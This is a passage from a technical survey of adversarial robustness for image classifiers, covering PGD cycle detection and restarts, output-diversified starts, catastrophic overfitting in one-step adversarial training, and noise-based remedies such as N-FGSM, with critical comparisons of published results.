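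The algorithm stores a short numerical fingerprint, or hash, of every perturbation and stops when the model makes an error or a fingerprint repeats. After a repeat, further steps would only revisit earlier perturbations, so stopping gives the same result as a full run. This works only if each step depends only on the current point. With momentum, for example, a step also depends on earlier steps, so the attack could return to the same point and leave it in a new direction.

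Doldo and colleagues tested twelve robust models with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all twelve, but the savings varied:

| Data | Share of steps saved on each model |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 91%, 91%, 90%, 42%, 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46%, 95%, 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2%, 96%, 96%, 2% |

The comparison run already stopped as soon as it fooled the model, so nearly all of the saving comes from pictures on which the attack never succeeded. Successful attacks took a median of only two or three steps. On most models, the median unsuccessful run entered a cycle within 100 steps. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no saving, more than half of the unsuccessful runs used all 1,000 steps without entering a cycle. Both are ensembles that mix the outputs of several networks.

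### What a new start adds after a cycle

The attacker can use the saved steps for restarts. In a second experiment, Doldo and colleagues jumped to a new random start whenever they detected a cycle, with a total of 500 steps per picture. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured on seven models under this attack and under Auto-PGD with five runs of 100 steps.

| Model | Stop at the first cycle | Jump to a new start | Auto-PGD |
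| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble with 85.2% clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 45.02% | 45.03% | 56.48% |
| Ensemble with 80.2% clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 40.30% | 40.33% | 51.01% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.93% | 38.68% | 38.46% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 47.85% | 48.41% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.02% | 61.92% | 69.35% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 58.78% | 70.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 59.34% | 58.38% |

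Jumping lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.34 points on five models. For XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-100, the 0.25-point drop took twelve times as many steps on the pictures that survived. On the two ensembles, accuracy was 0.01 and 0.03 points higher with jumps, or one and three pictures out of 10,000. Adding restarts to an identical first run can't make an attack weaker, so the two versions must have differed before the first jump, perhaps in their starting point or in rounding.

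Doldo and colleagues conclude from the last column that PGD with a fixed step is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but some of their Auto-PGD figures look wrong. For Carmon2019 they report 69.35%, whereas Croce and Hein got 61.47% with the same loss, budget, and numbers of runs and steps. The two papers' PGD figures for this model nearly agree, at 62.02% and 61.86%, so the difference probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD.

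The RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, complemented by attacks adapted to individual defences (*RobustBench*, 2020), provides a looser check. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so its figures should be somewhat lower than those of Auto-PGD alone. For Carmon2019, RobustBench gives 59.53%, 2 points below Croce and Hein's result and 10 points below that of Doldo and colleagues. The gap is also large for the two ensembles, which RobustBench lists at 38.72% and 35.15%. For XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-10, the gap exceeds 12 points, based on the 57.58% in a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. For XCiT-L12 on CIFAR-100, the leaderboard's 35.08% is only about 3 points lower, which is plausible.

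On two of the three models without such a large gap in the table itself, Auto-PGD was stronger than PGD with jumps, so the results don't show that a fixed step is generally better.

Doldo and colleagues also object that the original comparison was unfair to PGD, because a fixed-step run that has entered a cycle wastes its remaining steps. This objection is reasonable for models on which cycles form after 30 or 40 steps, but it matters less for Carmon2019, where the median unsuccessful run took 442 steps to end and Croce and Hein allowed only 100.

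### Starts that differ in the output

Output-diversified initialisation, the remedy mentioned earlier for random starts with nearly identical outputs, comes from Tashiro, Song and Ermon's *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020). For each restart, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. If w is the list of weights and f(x) is the list of logits, they take two steps of the form

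x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sign(∇(w·f(x_t)))),

and then run the ordinary attack. One restart may begin by raising the scores of "cat" and "ship", for example, and the next by raising "frog" and lowering "cat".

On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two such starts was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for uniform random starts. Two ordinary PGD steps raised the distance only to 0.43, so the gain comes from the random directions.

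Tashiro and colleagues then compared both kinds of start on three adversarially trained models, with 20 restarts and the same total number of steps for each kind.

| Data | Uniform starts | Output-diversified starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The CIFAR-10 result used 20 steps per restart, or 400 gradients per picture. An earlier, tuned PGD attack on the same model used 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, 450 times as many gradients, and lowered accuracy to 44.51%. Ordinary restarts are therefore weak on robust models partly because they repeat nearly the same search. But there was little room left for improvement, since Tashiro and colleagues lowered accuracy only to 44.00% with 150 steps per restart.

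Diversified starts helped little on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest this is because the MNIST model is less nonlinear, so varying the pixels already varies the outputs more.

The attacker can also vary the goal between runs. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of an untargeted attack with nine runs that each aimed at a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs were stronger in 35 of 36 cases. Switching to them lowered accuracy from 60.64% to 59.54% on Carmon2019, and from 48.96% to 37.29% on the feature-scattering model. Nine runs take more computation than five, but four extra random starts would hardly explain a difference of almost 12 points. On MNIST, random restarts usually did better than changing the target.

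### Restarts in evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use one to five runs. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, compares image models under PGD from a single uniform start, according to its appendix. Durgule measures robust accuracy with three starts and counts a picture as robust only if the attack fails from all three.

Several papers use restarts to check results from a single start. Takahashi and colleagues repeated their attacks on differential attention with three random starts per image. The attacks succeeded more often, but models with differential attention were still generally more vulnerable than those with ordinary attention. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes reusing old adversarial examples in training, reports that more steps or restarts lowered its CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only slightly.

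*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders by an attack-based measure, once with one restart and once with five. The rank correlation was above 0.97, where 1 means the same order. This supports using few restarts to compare those encoders, but it doesn't show that the measured accuracies are close to the true ones. The paper runs every restart at two step sizes, so its "five restarts" are ten runs.

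The measured damage also depends on how a study combines its runs. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tests agents that must find routes across a shared grid while an attacker alters what they observe. It repeats the attack from five starts and reports the lowest success rate. If it computes each rate over all episodes before taking the lowest, it can understate the damage. Suppose there are two episodes, and one run makes the agents fail only in the first while another makes them fail only in the second. Each run leaves a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who keeps the more damaging run for each episode leaves 0%.

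## Random noise in one-step adversarial training

Adversarial training puts a gradient attack inside the training loop. For training inputs x_i with labels y_i and a model with weights θ, the developer wants to

minimise over θ the sum over i of max L(x_i + η_i, y_i; θ), where each maximum is over all η_i with ‖η_i‖_∞ ≤ ε.

L is the cross-entropy, and the attack approximates the inner maximum.

Each update in adversarial training takes T gradients for the attack and one for the weights. That makes eight backward passes with seven-step PGD and two with FGSM, compared with one in ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured 104.9 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 for seven-step PGD and 25.4 seconds for FGSM, close to the expected factor of four. They reached 45% robust accuracy with one-step training in 6 minutes, whereas the original training code of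 Mądry and colleagues took 83 hours on the same hardware. But PGD training took only 17 minutes with the same network, learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic as the one-step training, so the one-step attack itself accounts for less than a threefold speedup.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on plain FGSM examples usually works for a while, then fails within a single pass through the training data. The model still resists FGSM but loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples had a similar weakness, which Tramèr and colleagues traced to misleading curvature near the data.

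Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the failure in detail for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In one epoch, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches and compared the last healthy checkpoint with the next one:

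| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

When the model collapses, a developer who tracks only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM sees an improvement. Even a short PGD attack is misleading, because accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the model. After the collapse, the one-step attack no longer finds harmful perturbations, so the developer is in effect training on clean data.

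### A random start before FGSM

The remedy of Wong and colleagues is to train on one step of PGD from a uniform random start r,

η = Clip(r + α sign(∇L(x + r))),

with α = 1.25ε as the recommended step size. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
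| FGSM from the clean input, step ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Start from the previous batch's perturbation, step ε | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues say their one-step method is as effective as PGD training. This claim holds in comparison with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported using a different network and a weaker test. The one-step method is 4.6 points behind PGD training with the same network and schedule.

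Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to find the true robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after one-step training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness from one-step training is not just gradient masking, at least on MNIST.

In the row for a step of 2ε, the perturbation retains none of the noise, so the collapse there means that evaluation noise alone did not protect the model. The third row suggests that the start need not be freshly drawn noise, since a perturbation left over from other pictures worked almost as well.

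The random start stops working at larger budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% robust accuracy with it, compared with 30.65% after ten-step PGD training. At the same budget, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that their model's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from a peak of 26.01% to 0.00% by the end of training, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 34.31% to 76.62%.

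Even 8/255 seems to be close to the limit. For a wide ResNet at this budget, Mehouachi and Jabari report 0.00% accuracy under PGD in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another. The two figures can hardly come from the same models, so some training runs must have collapsed while others did not.

### Larger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training picture that happens before the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

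η = r + α sign(∇L(x + r)),

where each entry of r is uniform between −k and k. The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε. Because N-FGSM doesn't clip the result to the budget, a pixel can move by up to 3ε. This would break the rules in a test, but a developer can train on any perturbation.

Clipping would cancel much of the gradient step. Suppose that k is 2ε, α is ε and the gradient pushes a pixel upwards. If the noise has already raised the pixel by more than ε, clipping puts it at the upper limit with or without the step. If the noise lies between −ε and 0, the step adds its full length. If the noise lies between −2ε and −ε or between 0 and ε, the step adds half its length on average. Averaged over all pixels, clipping therefore halves the step's contribution. De Jorge and colleagues measured a similar shrinkage and found that clipping lowered robust accuracy, more so with stronger noise.

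On ImageNet, they compared three methods that cost about the same, again using 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random start with clipping | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |

At the smallest budget, where plain FGSM didn't collapse, adding noise brought no gain. N-FGSM's lead over the random start is small at every budget. That lead is much larger on CIFAR-10 with large budgets. At 16/255, Mehouachi and Jabari measured 25.11% accuracy under PGD for N-FGSM and zero for the random start, which had collapsed.

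N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had proposed for larger budgets. GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at the clean input and at a random nearby point differ in direction. The penalty requires second derivatives, so training takes about three times as much computation as with N-FGSM. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign step by step. They found that they could drop the alignment and keep only noise on the image.

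The noise level still needs tuning. De Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise level k to 3ε for a budget of 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and to 4ε for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. N-FGSM also fell further behind ten-step PGD training as the budget grew. Two-step PGD training collapsed at larger budgets, so a second gradient step does not replace the noise.

### Does the noise work by shrinking the perturbation?

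Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because the training examples cover the whole budget, whereas FGSM without it changes every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that this diversity is not crucial. They credit the shorter average perturbation, because the linear approximation of the loss is more accurate for smaller perturbations.

We can check this explanation by calculating the mean squared change per pixel, assuming that the sign of the gradient is independent of the noise. By symmetry, we only need to consider a positive sign.

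- **FGSM.** Every pixel changes by ε, so the mean square is ε².
- **Random start with clipping.** A share α/(2ε) of the pixels ends at the limit ε, and the other changes are spread evenly between α − ε and ε. This gives a mean square of ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε), in line with the length formula given earlier. It is 0.67ε² for α = ε and 0.79ε² for α = 1.25ε.
- **N-FGSM.** The noise has mean square k²/3 and the step has α². The cross term averages to zero under the independence assumption. With k = 2ε and α = ε, the sum is 4ε²/3 + ε² = 2.33ε².

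N-FGSM's perturbations thus have more than twice the mean square of FGSM's, yet N-FGSM avoids the collapse that FGSM suffers. This counts against the shrinking account, as de Jorge and colleagues also argue. Dropping the independence assumption does not overturn this objection. For N-FGSM's mean square to fall to ε², the gradient's sign would have to oppose the noise strongly enough for r times the sign to average −0.67ε, when even perfect opposition gives only −ε.

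A weaker version of the account would count only the distance from the point where the developer computes the gradient, because the linear approximation has to hold over that distance. The table compares both quantities with the outcomes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Width" is the largest noise per pixel. The accuracy in the last row comes from Mehouachi and Jabari, who used a wider network. The other accuracies come from Wong and colleagues and de Jorge and colleagues.

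| Training perturbation | Mean squared size, in ε² | Mean squared distance from the gradient point, in ε² | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Clipped, width ε, step ε | 0.67 | 0.67 | 44.01% |
| Clipped, width ε, step 1.25ε | 0.79 | 0.91 | 46.06% |
| Clipped, width ε, step 2ε | 1 | 1.33 | 0% |
| Unclipped, width ε, step 1.25ε | 1.90 | 1.56 | 49.68% |
| Unclipped, width ε, step 1.5ε | 2.58 | 2.25 | 0% |
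| Unclipped, width 2ε, step ε | 2.33 | 1 | 49.51% |

The first four rows fit both versions of the account, but the unclipped methods fit neither. In the fifth row, the linear approximation has to cover a larger distance than in FGSM, yet the trained model is still robust.

The ratio of noise width to step size separates these cases better. Training collapsed where the width was at most 0.67 times the step, but not where it was at least 0.8 times the step. There are only seven cases, and N-FGSM needed more noise elsewhere, which shows that the threshold varies with the data and the perturbation budget. But the pattern agrees with de Jorge and colleagues, who varied the two settings separately and found that a longer step needs more noise. In their tests, training with a longer step and no noise always collapsed, and noise without a gradient step gave little robustness.

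N-FGSM's success suggests that the noise changes the model rather than the attack. Training on noisy copies of each picture minimises the smoothed loss described earlier. If the original loss has no kinks and the noise is small, the smoothed loss exceeds it by about k²/6 times the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. Minimising the smoothed loss therefore penalises upward curvature, four times as strongly for k = 2ε as for k = ε. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss after training and saw a distorted surface for FGSM and for the clipped random start, but not for N-FGSM or GradAlign. The plots fit this explanation but do not prove it, since any method that avoids the collapse might leave a smooth surface.

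### One protocol for all methods

Most of these comparisons use different networks and schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods in one codebase without extra data, with three seeds per method and a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of them. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the seeds.

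| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
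| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a model that collapses late in training still gets a respectable score. This is why plain FGSM scores 37% instead of zero. Results with the random start vary widely on CIFAR-10, which suggests the same instability near 8/255 as before.

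Larger noise without clipping gains 2.5 to 4.7 points over the clipped random start and needs no extra computation. N-FGSM also beats plain PGD training on all three datasets, but it is 1 to 3 points behind PGD with averaged weights. The second comparison is fairer because Pan and Yao also average the weights of the one-step methods.

LIET closes most of the remaining gap and is slightly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, the strongest one-step methods in the benchmark start the attack away from the clean image and penalise differences between the model's scores at the starting point and at the attacked point. These features don't guarantee a good result, since NuAT also penalises inconsistent scores but does well only on CIFAR-10 and badly on the two harder datasets.

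### Training without noise

Noise is not necessary to avoid the collapse. According to *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), noise-free FGSM training on CIFAR-10 does not collapse with a step of 4/255. Shrinking the perturbation can therefore prevent the collapse, although N-FGSM prevents it without doing so. The 4/255 result is also evidence against the coverage explanation, because every pixel still moves by one fixed amount. FGSM with the GradAlign penalty also avoids the collapse without noise, and it reached 48.14% accuracy under PGD in tests by de Jorge and colleagues.

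Mehouachi and Jabari keep the budget and change the norm. They observed that the collapse comes with concentrated gradients, where a few pixels have much larger entries than the rest. Their method replaces the sign step with the l_p step, which moves pixels with small gradient entries less, and chooses the dual exponent q separately for each picture:

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1)/ΔH.

θ is the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. ΔH is the average of log |g_i| weighted by |g_i|, minus the unweighted average. The developer sets β, and β = 0 gives the ordinary sign step. For gradient entries with a normal distribution, θ is 37 degrees and ΔH is about 0.69, so β = 0.02 gives p ≈ 72. An entry a hundred times smaller than another then still moves 94% as far. The step moves clearly away from FGSM only when the gradient is more concentrated than this.

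On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, the noiseless method was more accurate than N-FGSM under PGD, by 51.31% to 49.51% at 8/255 and by 37.16% to 25.11% at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, its leads shrank to 0.8 and 3.4 points, so most of its advantage at 16/255 appeared only under PGD, the weaker attack.

Mehouachi and Jabari also ran their method under the benchmark's protocol, alone and with two additions. One was uniform noise of width ε, added before the step without clipping to the budget afterwards. The other was a penalty on differences between the model's scores at the noisy start and at the attacked point.

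| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Cost relative to FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l_p step | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| l_p step, noise and consistency penalty | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| FGSM step, noise and consistency penalty | 49.34% on two seeds, 39.21% on the third | 1.40 |

The method was designed to work without noise, but its best recipe includes it. The experiment doesn't isolate the noise's contribution, because both additions were introduced at the same time. On CIFAR-100, the noiseless version collapsed late in training with the same β, while the combination trained stably on every seed.

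The last row of the table also shows that noise alone is not enough. On one of three seeds, the FGSM version collapsed at epoch 37, when its validation accuracy under PGD fell from 47% to 16%. On the other two seeds, it was 0.3 points behind the l_p version. In this recipe, the l_p step mainly made training more reliable and also improved clean accuracy by about 3 points.

Mehouachi and Jabari offer a reason why noise and a lower p might have similar effects. They prove that adding uniform noise to a concentrated gradient probably makes it more even, provided that the noise exceeds enough of the small entries. Noise weaker than every entry makes it less even on average. This would fit the failures with too little noise, but, as they point out, the theorem is about noise added to the gradient. N-FGSM adds noise to the image, and the network may turn it into a very different change in the gradient.

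### Accounts of the collapse

Researchers broadly agree that the immediate problem is the loss bending so sharply between the start and end of the step that the gradient at the start no longer leads to a high loss. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracks this with the cosine between two gradients that one-step training already computes, at the noisy start and at the attacked input. In its example, the cosine began to drop about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan saw a similar cosine, between the training attack's direction and PGD's, decline over 200 to 300 batches.

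Explanations differ on why the loss bends. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, starts from abnormal adversarial examples, on which the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it, as the overshooting step did on the one-pixel loss η − 50η². In Lin's account, training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, however, N-FGSM with this remedy scored slightly lower than N-FGSM alone on CIFAR-10, and 2 points lower on CIFAR-100.

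Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed step size. They tested a collapsed model that had trained at 8/255 and found that its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The model had learned to resist steps of about the training length and little else. Their remedy draws a different step size for every pixel, between zero and an upper limit α* that depends on the curvature:

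α* = α_0/(1 − v), up to a fixed maximum.

Here α_0 is a reference step size and v is a running average of the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at its start. For example, if the loss is η − 50η² and α_0 is 0.005, the slope falls from 1 to 0.5, so v is 0.5 and α* is 0.01, exactly where the loss peaks. The method keeps the uniform random start.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer. They argue that FGSM perturbations of a collapsing model carry a weak pattern specific to the true class, and that the model learns to predict the label from it. To test this, they added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation of its class. With this term and a random start at 16/255, the final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99% instead of zero. The paper also reports that the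 sign patterns of different classes overlapped completely after the collapse. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a pattern that reveals the class should keep them apart.

Lin similarly describes shortcuts in the network that make it appear robust when it isn't, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training. If a model learns such shortcuts because they make the training examples easier, the training loss should fall as they form, but Pan reports no such fall. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss.

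The comparison may understate the reward, because Pan measured the loss against the averaged weights, not the raw weights just before the collapse. The accounts may also describe different stages. Pan's measurements cover the batches around the collapse at 8/255, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked several epochs later at 16/255. By then, accuracy under FGSM had risen sharply, which implies that the training examples had become easy. A drift could make a shortcut possible, and later training could then strengthen it.

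The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the window that Pan examined. Pan therefore tried a repair that takes little computation, resetting the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than a threshold. Pan applied it to a one-step method that starts from random signs times ε/2 and penalises differences between clean and attacked scores. Despite the noise, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, while none collapsed with it. With the reset, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with PGD training with averaged weights, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly ahead of it. The reset failed for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.
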